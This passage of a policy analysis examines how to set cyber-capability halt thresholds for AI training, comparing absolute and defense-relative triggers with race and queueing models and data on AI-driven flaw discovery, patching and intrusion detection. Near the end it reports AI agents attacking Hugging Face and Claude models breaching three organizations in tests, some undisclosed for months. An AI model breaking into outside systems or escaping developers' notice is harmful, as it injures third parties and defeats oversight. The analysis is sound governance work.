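If the threshold is set by the best defender, such as a cloud company, training continues until a model can break into that company's systems. By then, models may have been able to break into most hospitals for years. The advantage is that the halt would be hard to dismiss as premature, because very few systems would be safe from a model that crossed the threshold. OpenAI's wording about "hardened" systems seems closer to this approach.

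If the threshold were set at what the weakest defender can withstand, one operator's poor security could stop everyone from training models. The halt would probably begin at once and might never end, because some critical operators are so badly protected that criminals can break in with ordinary tools, and almost any capable model could do the same.

Meta's standard of typical security for each class of target is a sensible compromise, since it judges attacks on hospitals against the security typical of hospitals. The framework also keeps the threshold from triggering constantly by counting an outcome only if nobody could achieve it, at that scale and cost, with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. If criminals can already break into a typical rural hospital cheaply, a model that can do the same would count only if it made such attacks much cheaper or far more widespread.

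This condition is reasonable for a company that wants to know what its own model adds, but it is less well suited to a government that wants to protect hospitals, because a threat to the operators who are already easiest to attack is the least likely to trigger a halt. The test also uses a typical hospital, so about half of real hospitals will be less secure than the one tested.

### The objection that nobody can measure the balance

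Critics of the offense-defense balance doubt that anyone can measure it. Jack Levy, a political scientist, reviewed the literature in 1984 and found scholars using the term for several different things, including the ease of conquering territory, relative cost and the advantage of striking first. He concluded that it was too vague to be useful in theoretical analysis. A much later commentary from the Cato Institute similarly argues that the literature became confused over how to measure the balance and even over its main variables, and that most cybersecurity scholars seem not to have noticed.

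Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, questioned whether the offense-defense balance explains anything. He examined railroads, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons, and found that technology occasionally favors one side but that beliefs about the balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. This matters less for a halt threshold, which depends on whether an attack would work, not on whether states will fight.

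Levy's objection is more serious. If a treaty stopped training "when AI gives offense the advantage in cyberspace", the parties could argue indefinitely about what that meant. One reply is to ask only whether AI is shifting the balance and in which direction. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) takes this approach because scholars have not agreed on where the balance stands now.

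Experts also disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) expect attackers to benefit more in the short term, although they think a coordinated effort could eventually shift the balance toward defenders. *Deception and Detection*, an article in the journal *International Security*, argues that defense has more to gain from automation. Even if experts agreed on which side benefits more, that wouldn't determine the level at which a halt rule should stop training.

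Slayton's answer is better. She agrees that claims about cyberspace as a whole are misguided, but holds that analysts can assess a specific operation between specific opponents. For example, a rule could depend on whether a model can lock a 50-bed hospital out of its patient records, starting from the open internet, for under \$10,000 and without staff noticing for a day. Evaluators can build that hospital network, staff it and run the attack. This test doesn't measure the offense-defense balance across cyberspace, but the rule doesn't need that measurement.

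This reply works well for the best-practice and time meanings, and for the attacker's half of the cost meaning. The AI Security Institute already prices attacks, at a few hundred dollars a run on its Zero Energy network. The reply works less well once the rule includes the value of an attack, because a government would have to estimate what a rival hopes to gain, and Slayton herself calls that value subjective. The reply also complicates the rule, because a defense-relative threshold that names its targets, attackers and defenders is as long and detailed as an absolute one, and someone has to keep that detail current.

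Meta has committed to a similar assessment. When a model reaches Meta's operational threshold for cyber capability, the company will compare the model's effects on attackers and defenders, taking into account their real motives, funding and skills. This comparison happens after the model has crossed the threshold, so it can inform Meta's response but does not determine whether the threshold was met.

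### Fifty targets, tested twice

Suppose an agreement lists 50 important systems, including hospitals, utilities and cloud services. Evaluators keep a frozen copy of each system from the day of signing, and for every test they build a current copy that matches how the operator now runs it. They attack both sets with the same model and budget. The absolute threshold is reached when the model breaks 25 of the frozen copies, and the defense-relative threshold is reached when it breaks 25 of the current ones.

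| Case | Frozen systems broken | Current systems broken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little has changed | 20 | 20 | Neither threshold triggers a halt |
| Defenses have improved faster than the model | 40 | 15 | Only the absolute threshold does |
| The model has improved faster than defenses | 45 | 30 | Both do |
| Defenses have decayed | 20 | 26 | Only the defense-relative threshold does |

When the scores are 40 and 15, the model is much more capable than the drafters were willing to accept, but operators have repaired or replaced most of what it could break. The absolute threshold still halts training, even though the listed systems are safer than when the model could break 20 of them. Whether the halt is a mistake depends partly on how safe systems outside the list are. If the 50 operators patch faster than others because they know evaluators are watching, a score of 15 will make the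 rest of the country look safer than it is.

The mix of operators matters too. If 30 of the 50 systems are small hospitals, a model can trigger a halt without breaking into any large company. If only ten are hospitals, it would also have to break into at least 15 other systems. The drafters therefore still have to choose between the cloud company and the hospital when they decide how many of each to include.

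The last case can arise without a new model. On the day of signing, the frozen and current copies are identical, so a model that breaks 20 of the frozen systems also breaks 20 of the current ones. Two years later, the same model still breaks 20 of the frozen systems but breaks 26 of the current ones, so training must stop even though no developer has made anything more dangerous. At least six systems have become easier to attack, perhaps because a supplier stopped issuing updates, an experienced administrator left, or a hospital connected a new scheduling program with its own flaws.

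One argument for this result is that people face more danger than they did two years earlier, whoever is responsible, and a stronger model would add to that danger. But halting training is a poor remedy for bad maintenance, because the model that can break 26 systems already exists and stopping work on its successor does not repair any of them.

The rule also gives developers and governments reasons to influence the score. A developer could end the halt by paying to repair two of the 26 systems, which would bring the score down to 24. This would be welcome if the developer also fixed the same problems in hospitals outside the list, but the rule gives it no reason to do so. A government that wanted to stop a rival's training could neglect the listed systems on its own territory, at some risk to itself. Neither tactic would work under an absolute threshold, because the frozen copies stay the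 same whatever operators do to their systems.

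## Whether a relative trigger can fire when both sides have the same AI

The main objection to a defense-relative threshold starts from the fact that defenders can use AI too. It runs as follows:

1. Attackers and defenders get the same models.
2. The models help both sides about equally.
3. Equal help leaves the balance between them unchanged.
4. The threshold therefore never triggers a halt, however capable the models become.

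The conclusion also requires the balance to start below the threshold. If the attackers' advantage already exceeds it, a balance that never moves would keep the halt in force forever.

### Who has the model on the day of the test

A halt rule applies to a model that is still in training or has just finished it. At that point only the developer has the model, so the claim that attackers and defenders share it is a forecast about what happens after release. Evaluators have to decide whether the defenders in the test also get the new model or only the best one they can already buy. If the defenders get the older model, the attacker has the better AI throughout the test, and the new model can cross the threshold if it is far enough ahead of the older one.

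For some dangers, the comparison should give defenders the older model because they wouldn't have the new one. This would be the case if someone stole the new model, or if the model itself attacked outside systems before its release. For an ordinary public release, it is fairer to give both sides the new model, unless the developer plans to give defenders a head start.

Andrew Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* describes three possible levels of access to the best models: a few organizations keep them to themselves, those organizations sell access but struggle to police how customers use it, or the models spread so widely that nobody can restrict them. The objection fits the last case best. Lohn's analysis suggests that even then, a government with classified data and tools could stay ahead in offensive operations without having better general-purpose AI than anyone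 else.

### Whether AI helps both sides equally

Lohn collected nine arguments for an attacker's advantage in cyberspace, nine for a defender's, and 48 claims about the nature of cyber conflict, then asked how AI would change each. He found 44 separate effects and no single answer. According to a summary from CSET, the Georgetown University research center where he works, AI will make computer networks larger and more complex, which leaves more to defend, but it could also reduce the number of connections that defenders have to watch. It could replace people who make mistakes with software that has its own weaknesses. Lohn thinks defenders could gain more than attackers if AI reliably does the work that now overwhelms defenders and if they keep up with the faster discovery of flaws.

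It would be a coincidence if 44 effects canceled out exactly, and some of the imbalances have clear causes. One is that defenders need reliable tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a lack of standard quality checks makes AI tools hard to adopt in critical sectors, a constraint attackers don't face. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* imagines a retailer whose new AI security system works well for ten months, then mistakes the Cyber Monday rush for an attack and blocks millions of customers. An attacker whose new tool fails can usually adjust it and try again.

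The cost of running the models may also favor attackers. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a think tank report, points out that the most powerful AI capabilities increasingly need a lot of computation with each use. Suppose a thorough AI search of one program costs \$2,000. A hospital group would have to spend \$800,000 to search all 400 of its programs, while an attacker could search just three for \$6,000. If the price fell to \$20 per program, the hospital group could search everything for \$8,000. A fall in price can therefore shift the advantage from attackers to defenders, even when both sides use the same tool and pay the same price per search.

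This argument is weaker for widely used software, because the maker can search a program once for all its customers, and can do so before release, when attackers don't yet have it. Golden Gate Institute adds that the world spends considerably more on cyber defense than on attack. The hospital group is more exposed in the software that only it uses and in how it has connected its systems, since nobody else will search those for it.

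AI probably won't help both sides equally, and which side gains more will vary with the target. Someone who holds the objection could reply that these differences are small. The objection would then depend on whether equal help would leave the balance unchanged.

### A race to one flaw

A simple model with invented numbers shows why a relative trigger might not fire when both sides have the same AI. Suppose a program contains an undiscovered flaw. An attacker finds it at a rate of *a* per month and a defender at a rate of *d* per month, where a rate of 0.1 means roughly a 10% chance in any month. Once the defender finds it, installing the fix takes a time *p*.

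The defender finds the flaw first with probability *d*/(*a* + *d*). To keep the attacker out, the defender also needs the attacker not to find it during the time *p*, which has probability exp(−*a*·*p*). The chance that the attacker finds the flaw before the fix is in place is therefore:

*P* = 1 − [*d*/(*a* + *d*)] · exp(−*a*·*p*)

| Case | *a* (per month) | *d* (per month) | *p* (months) | Attacker finds it before the fix |
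|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 32% |
| Both sides find flaws ten times faster | 1 | 3 | 1 | 72% |
| The same, with patch time halved | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 55% |
| The same, with patch time cut tenfold | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 32% |
| Attacker ten times faster, defender a hundred times faster, same patch time | 1 | 30 | 1 | 64% |

When both sides get the same help with discovery, the defender still finds the flaw first 75% of the time. But the attacker's chance of finding it during the month before the fix is installed rises from about 10% to about 63%. If installation still takes a month, even a defender who now discovers flaws a hundred times faster is worse off than at the start.

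Suppose a rule halts training when the attacker wins more than half of these races. If patching still takes one month, the rule is triggered once both sides find flaws about four times faster than before. If they find flaws ten times faster, defenders would have to cut patch time to about 12 days to stay below the threshold. The balance stays the same only if AI speeds up patching as much as it speeds up discovery. That is a lot to expect, because even if AI writes a fix in minutes, a hospital may still need to test it and find a night when it can take the system offline.

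When both sides search ten times faster, the attacker finds the flaw in time more often but has less time to use it. In the first case, an attacker who finds the flaw in time can use it for about three and a half months, on average, before it is fixed. With the faster search, this falls to less than four weeks. A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year could be worse off, while a criminal who needs one weekend to lock a hospital's files would be better off. A threshold based on the number of break-ins would be closer to firing, while one based on how long intruders can stay might be further from it.

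### Two larger models

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi et al., 2026) analyzes a similar race in which the time to install a fix varies randomly. With an average installation time of one month and the same discovery rates, its formula gives the attacker a 32% chance of winning before AI and 62.5% after the tenfold speed-up. The result is slightly milder than with a fixed installation time because some fixes arrive quickly.

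They also let attackers draw in other attackers, so the number exploiting a flaw grows until someone fixes it. In their example, attackers exploit each flaw an average of 34 times. If attackers arrive twice as fast and defenders find and patch flaws twice as fast, the average becomes infinite. Patching easily keeps up, but the number of attackers now grows faster than defenders can discover flaws. A few flaws go unnoticed for so long that they make the average infinite, even though attackers don't exploit every flaw endlessly.

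This example is a warning that patching isn't always the weak point, but it depends heavily on one assumption. Cosandal and colleagues did not change how fast each attacker exploits a flaw and moves on, so the crowd grew more than three times as fast when arrival rates only doubled. If that speed had also doubled, their formula would give about seven exploits per flaw, far fewer than the original 34. Small changes in what "equal help" covers can therefore reverse the answer.

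Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, apply a fourfold speed-up to everything, including the rate at which new flaws appear. The backlog of open flaws stays the same and attackers still exploit about 41% of flaws, but four times as many flaws pass through the system, so the number of exploits rises from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If patching doesn't speed up, the number rises to 13.23.

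In the equal case, the attacker's chance of winning each race stays the same, so a threshold based on that chance would not trigger a halt, as the objection predicts. A threshold based on net harm still could, because four times as many exploits will probably do more damage. The objection is strongest against thresholds that use a ratio or a success rate.

### What the race leaves out

The formula treats patch time as a single period in which the flaw stays secret, but attackers can study a fix as soon as it is public. Suppose writing the fix takes half a month, installing it takes another half, and attackers work out the flaw at a rate of 2 per month once the fix is out. At pre-AI discovery rates, the attacker's chance rises from 32% to 74%. Cosandal and colleagues cite a real example, a 2026 campaign against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print management program. The attacker used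 hundreds of AI agents, was running code on a victim's machine in under four hours and compromised at least 440 exposed systems in 48 countries.

Patch time can also increase when there are more flaws to fix. In the queueing model that Cosandal and colleagues use, a team that can fix ten flaws a month and receives eight takes an average of half a month from receiving a flaw to fixing it. If it receives nine and a half, the average rises to two months. AI that helps programmers write more code could therefore increase patch time even if the code had no more flaws per line.

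Detection helps the defender because an attacker may reveal a flaw by using it. The formula counts the attacker as the winner as soon as he finds the flaw, even though he still has to use it to break in. Golden Gate Institute uses the term "burning" a zero-day for an attack that defenders notice, which lets them identify the flaw and fix it. Good detection could keep the actual break-in rate well below 72% and make attackers more reluctant to use a valuable flaw on a minor target.

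### When the flaws run out

The race also treats each flaw separately and ignores how many there are. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, start from the total number and reach a more hopeful conclusion. Their program has *N* flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find *A* of them and the defender enough to find *D*, each searching at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of zero-days, as long as neither side has found everything, is:

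*S* = *A* · (*N* − *D*)/*N*

Suppose an attacker and a defender put equal effort into searching a program with 100 flaws. If each finds 10, the attacker can expect nine usable zero-days, which are flaws the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. At 90 the number falls back to nine, and at 100 it is zero. Growing investment by both sides favors attackers at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, and later favors defenders, because they have found most of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling. They also find it in ground invasions, where a larger defending army can eventually cover every point along a border.

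The example undermines the objection in another way, because the attacker's success rises and then falls even though the ratio of effort never changes. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) attributes this to the fact that an attacker can use any flaw the defender has overlooked, but a fixed system has only a finite number of flaws.

As both sides get faster, the attacker's chance approaches 100% in the race, while his supply of zero-days approaches zero in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. The results differ because Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it, as if patching took no time, and assumes that no new flaws appear. If patching is slow, the same program would go through a dangerous period, when attackers and defenders both find nearly every flaw, and then a quiet one once those flaws are patched. A halt rule could be triggered in the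 first period but not the second, even if the AI hadn't changed.

The quiet period lasts only if new flaws appear slowly. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defense to have the advantage in the long run if defenders can find most flaws and find them faster than new ones appear. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove a related result for attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts. Defenders will eventually block every possible attack if the number of attacks is finite, each unblocked attack has some minimum chance of being found in each round of testing, and fixes work and stay in place. With 1,000 possible attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, their bound guarantees a 99% chance of finishing within 231 rounds, or about four and a half years of weekly testing. If new attacks keep becoming possible, defenders can still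 block each one eventually, but some may remain unblocked at any moment.

Nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains, and the number that matters depends on who is searching. GPT-6 Cyber found flaws in Firefox that earlier AI models had missed. Defenders who had fixed everything the older models could find would still have been vulnerable to attackers using the new one. Each large advance in AI could therefore begin another dangerous period. The weeks around a new model's release are the most informative time to test a defense-relative threshold, because a test several months later could miss the danger.

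### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Both models depend on how likely a defender is to find the flaw that an attacker has found. The best-known data predate modern AI. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart, examined a private collection of zero-days from 2002 to 2016. CyberScoop reported that outsiders had discovered only 0.87% of the flaws after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. If this is typical, a flaw that a defender finds and fixes will rarely be one that a particular attacker has found.

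*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap. In its data, 12.7% of flaws were independently discovered a second time, with rates ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. Earlier studies had reported between 1% and 9%. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the original disclosure, which suggests that researchers often search the same places at the same time.

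The two studies measure different things, so neither refutes the other. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* explains that the RAND data are a small and possibly unusual sample, and that they record how often flaws became public. The data would not show whether a rival intelligence agency had quietly found one of those flaws, so the true overlap between attackers could be higher than 5.7% a year.

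Even so, the RAND figure gives a rough idea of how slow discovery used to be. It corresponds to a rate of about 0.005 per month, far below the 0.3 in the table. If attacker and defender both start at 0.005 and patching takes one month, the attacker wins 50% of the races. The attacker wins 52% if both become ten times faster, and 70% if both become a hundred times faster. The first tenfold improvement has little effect because discovery is still so slow that a month's delay in patching makes little difference. A defense-relative threshold could therefore go years without triggering a halt and then be crossed quickly, so a long period without a halt would be weak evidence that the objection was right.

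AI may also make the two sides' discoveries overlap more. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized tools might find more of the same flaws than people do, because people's habits vary, and they calculate that this would favor defenders. In the extreme case, attacker and defender run the same model on the same program and find the same flaw on the same day. The attacker can then exploit it until the defender patches it, which in the earlier example takes two days at the cloud company and 90 at the hospital. Greater overlap would therefore help the cloud company much more than the hospital.

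### Whether attackers need only one success

The opposite worry is that the trigger would be met from the first day. *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (Healey, 2021) argues that attackers have had the advantage across the internet as a whole for decades. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* gives one of the usual reasons, that a defender has to work much harder to prevent a single break-in than a dedicated attacker does to carry one out.

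If a network has ten separate flaws and an attacker has a 32% chance of finding each one in time, he has a 98% chance of finding at least one. After the tenfold speed-up in discovery, that chance is almost exactly 100%. A rule that halted training whenever a model could find one usable flaw would have applied before AI, and it would barely distinguish that situation from the one after the speed-up.

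But finding a way in is seldom enough, and defenders who fail to stop the first break-in can still prevent most of the harm. Lohn lists both the argument that attackers need only one success and the argument that they must get past every defense, and each is true of a different part of an attack. Suppose an intruder who has entered a hospital's network needs six more steps to reach its patient records and lock them, and staff have a 20% chance of catching him at each step. He completes the attack 26% of the time. If AI raises the chance of catching him to 40% at each step, he succeeds only 5% of the time.

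Slayton's policy brief for the Belfer Center at Harvard argues that much of the attacker's apparent advantage comes from comparing a simple goal with a difficult one. Getting into some computer somewhere is easy, while keeping every intruder out of a large organization is very hard. A threshold can avoid this uneven comparison by giving the attacker a specific, harder goal, as in the 50-bed hospital example. Which side would win is then not obvious in advance, and it can change as attack and defense improve.

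The number of targets must be specified just as carefully. If a model has only a 1% chance of breaking into each of 1,000 hospitals, and the outcomes are independent, it will almost certainly break into at least one. A rule that halted training when a model could break into at least one hospital in the country would therefore be triggered almost at once. A rule that required success against a tenth of them would not, because this model would break into only about ten on average.

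## What AI has done so far for patching and detection

The model of the race between attacker and defender used invented numbers, but a defense-relative threshold would need real ones. Defenders have to find flaws, write fixes, install them, and notice and contain intruders. AI has clearly sped up finding flaws. There is much less evidence that it has sped up the other three steps, and installation was already getting slower before the most capable models arrived.

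### Finding flaws

Firefox offers the best before-and-after comparison, because Mozilla rates and counts the flaws itself. In March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it had fixed in 2025. A month later, Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of these as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Among the bugs Mozilla fixed around that time, one was 15 years old and another was 20.

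A high-severity flaw in Firefox is usually not enough on its own to break into someone's computer. Mozilla rates severity by how the program crashes, usually without building an attack to check. Firefox also runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the machine, so an attacker normally has to combine several flaws. A threshold based on the number of flaws would therefore overstate what an attacker could do with them.

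Other defenders report similar gains. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets selected organizations use Mythos Preview on their own software before attackers have an equally capable model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws in the first month. Several told the company they were finding flaws more than ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organizations would join.

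Outsiders can't check the partners' totals, and the security expert Bruce Schneier is suspicious of them. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks for trust. He also rejects the claim that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models.

Anthropic's own scans of open-source software are easier to check. By late May, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws as high-severity or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of them and found that 91% were real but only 62% deserved the rating. About three months later, Garrity (2026) made a similar comparison in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the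 maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Garrity also writes that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five reports and confirmed one vulnerability.

These checks are a good reason to discount the headline figures, but even if only half of the 6,202 flaws deserve their rating, one model found about 3,100 serious flaws in a few months. Defenders who have such a model can find far more flaws than they could a year earlier.

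Attackers would gain the same ability from the same model. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. In Firefox, at least, Mythos mainly made finding bugs faster, and the race model also represents AI as a gain in speed.

Garrity also counted 18 flaws that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them, so different searchers may be finding the same flaws. Part of this overlap is due to Anthropic holding back its reports, which gives others more time to find the flaws.

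### Writing fixes

Mozilla largely kept up with the new discoveries. It shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026. In April it shipped 423, including 41 for flaws that outsiders reported. At the 2025 rate, fixing the 271 flaws in Firefox 150 alone would have taken most of a year.

This took a great deal of human work. More than 100 people contributed code, and others removed duplicate reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla had also spent months building the software that runs the models and sends their findings to the right engineers. Mozilla doesn't give a cost, but the number of contributors and their long days suggest that AI had not yet made fixing cheap.

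Few open-source projects have that many people. Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the flaws it has reported to such projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May 22, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them to November 2. The May count of candidate flaws comes from Anthropic's Glasswing report.

| Anthropic's open-source scans | May 22 | November 2 |
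|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. Most of the candidates haven't reached a maintainer, because people have to check them first.

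In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average probably understates the typical wait, because it can't include flaws that are still unpatched. Even if all 629 patches went to flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, 61% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

Some of the backlog may not be real. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and reports Anthropic sends without outside review may include false alarms. Maintainers also appear to fix the worst flaws sooner. By May they had patched 14% of high-severity and critical flaws, compared with 6% of all flaws. Anthropic's other explanation was that most projects were still within the customary 90 days between a private report and publication. By November that period had passed for every flaw in the May count.

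The dashboard needs an audit. Garrity found that it listed 421 patched flaws when Anthropic's detailed ledger showed only 202 as fixed. He also found more entries marked as withdrawn or duplicate than as fixed, which made him doubt the reported share of genuine findings. If the decision to halt training depended on how quickly defenders repair flaws, a discrepancy this large could change it.

Several maintainers have told Anthropic that they are short of capacity, and some have asked it to report flaws more slowly. *Security Stagflation*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, attributes the closure of bug-reporting programs at curl and HackerOne to similar backlogs. A maintainer who already has more reports than he can handle gains little from another hundred, and may take longer to reach a dangerous one among them. The race model leaves this out because it assumes that a faster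 search always helps the defender.

Companies have patched flaws faster in code they own. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes, users patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, or about 700 a week. That is 30 times the rate in the open-source program. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to ownership, since a company can change its own code without waiting for a volunteer. The comparison is rough because Anthropic doesn't state how serious these flaws were or how many customers took part. Still, AI seems to speed up repairs considerably when its users have the authority and staff to act on its suggestions.

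### Installing fixes

Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws doesn't show how many users have installed the patches.

The best figures on patch installation concern flaws that attackers are known to have used, which organizations have most reason to fix quickly. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalog of these flaws. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that organizations fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the typical organization had 50% more of these flaws to fix.

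Much of the data came from Qualys, a security company that contributed more than a billion repair records. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it in these records held steady at nine days. Verizon's figure is much longer, at 43 days, probably because most machines get a fix early but an organization has fully fixed a flaw only when the last machine has it. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of instances were still open, up from 27% the year before. About 9% had no prospect of closing soon.

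The Qualys figures also show how much the answer depends on the measure. An instance here is roughly one flaw on one machine. The last two rows are calculated from the company's totals.

| Instances of flaws in CISA's catalog | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 68.7 million | 527.3 million |
| Still open after four weeks | 31 million | 184 million |
| Closed within four weeks | about 38 million | about 343 million |
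| Share still open | 45% | 35% |

Defenders closed nine times as many instances within four weeks in 2025 as in 2022, and a smaller share stayed open, so their capacity rose on either measure. But six times as many instances were left open, because the total workload was almost eight times as large. Some of the growth may reflect Qualys monitoring more machines. The change would count as an improvement under a threshold based on the share of machines an attacker can enter, but might count as a decline under one based on total harm.

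In 2025, organizations fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws before CISA added those flaws to its catalog, 30% more than the year before, but the share they fixed early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. Verizon suggests the data may show a "speed of light" for repair, a limit on how fast any process can go while people have to approve each change. Abbasi concludes that only automation can close the gap. The argument is plausible, though a company that sells security software has an interest in it.

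None of this measures the effect of the newest models, and Verizon's data end in November 2025, five months before Glasswing began. Operators were already falling behind on installing patches, and AI has since added many more fixes to install. Palo Alto Networks, for example, put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. The workload doesn't have to rise in proportion, because one Firefox update installs hundreds of fixes at once. It will grow faster for operators with many separate programs, especially those that have to test each update before installing it.

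Verizon also reports that breaches began with a software flaw in 38% of cases in manufacturing, 34% in education, 22% in finance and 20% in healthcare. Staff errors cause many healthcare breaches, so the low share there doesn't mean that hospitals patch quickly. Across all industries the share was 31%, so even perfect patching wouldn't fix the weaknesses behind most breaches. Some of those weaknesses last longer than software flaws. Verizon found that outside suppliers took almost eight months to correct half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions in their cloud accounts.

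Meanwhile, attackers have become much faster. Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, measures the average time from the release of a patch to the first attack that uses the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that this time fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, and that Mandiant estimates minus seven days for 2025. A negative number means that, on average, the first attack comes before the patch. Adding those seven days to Verizon's median of 43 days suggests that a typical organization could be exposed to such a flaw for about seven weeks.

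A few zero-days have a large effect on this average. SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026) reports that Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, fewer than the record of 100. The three flaws that attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 cases were all zero-days, but installing patches quickly still mattered. At least two groups exploited one of them, in Microsoft's SharePoint, before a patch existed, and three more exploited it afterward. An organization that installed the patch at once would have avoided the later attackers.

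### Noticing and containing intruders

Investigators measure detection by dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's entry and discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts Mandiant's median at 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The measure leaves out intruders nobody has found, so it makes detection look better than it is.

The rise may reflect a change in the mix of attackers rather than worse defense. Spies and North Koreans working in IT jobs under false identities stayed hidden for a median of 122 days, and Help Net Security reports that such cases drove much of the increase. Espionage groups' share of the groups Mandiant observed doubled from 2024. A threshold based on median dwell time could therefore have come closer to triggering a halt without defenders getting any worse.

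Other figures are mixed. Organizations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43%, and took about nine days to do so. When someone outside had to tell them, the median time to detection was 25 days, up from 11. It seems that more organizations are monitoring their own networks well, while those that aren't have fallen further behind.

Nine days is far too slow against an attacker who wants to lock a hospital's files over a weekend. Often one criminal group breaks in and another carries out the attack. The median time before the second group took over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools as it enters. Kutscher advises security teams to treat even routine alerts as urgent. Containment has also become harder because ransomware groups now destroy backups as well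 as locking files.

Routers and the devices that connect remote workers often report little activity and can't run ordinary detection software, so attackers hide there. Intruders using a tool called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organizations delete their activity logs after 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they can no longer see how the intruder got in.

Almost all of these figures reflect detection without much help from AI. Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as the year AI directly caused breaches, so they are also weak evidence of how well defenders would cope with attackers using the newest models.

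Evidence of AI's effect on defense is mostly anecdotal. One Glasswing partner, a bank, used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent \$1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account. That result is useful, but a detection rate can't be calculated from a single success. Nor can one be calculated from the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test, because nobody on the defending side responded to the attack. A better experiment would run the same attack many times against the same staffed network, with and without AI monitoring, and record how often and how quickly the staff caught it. Without results like these, nobody can say whether a defense-relative threshold should credit defenders with better detection.

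Real incidents with AI agents are still too few to fill the gap. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, covers an attack on Hugging Face that ran from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, so it noticed within five days. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on July 20, nine days after it began. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that on July 30 Anthropic disclosed three breaches from tests that went back to April. The earliest may have gone undisclosed for about three months, although those involved could have known sooner. Hugging Face disclosed its attack before OpenAI had recognized that its own agents were responsible, which casts doubt on any rule that relies on developers to report such attacks promptly.

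### Whether established defenses still work

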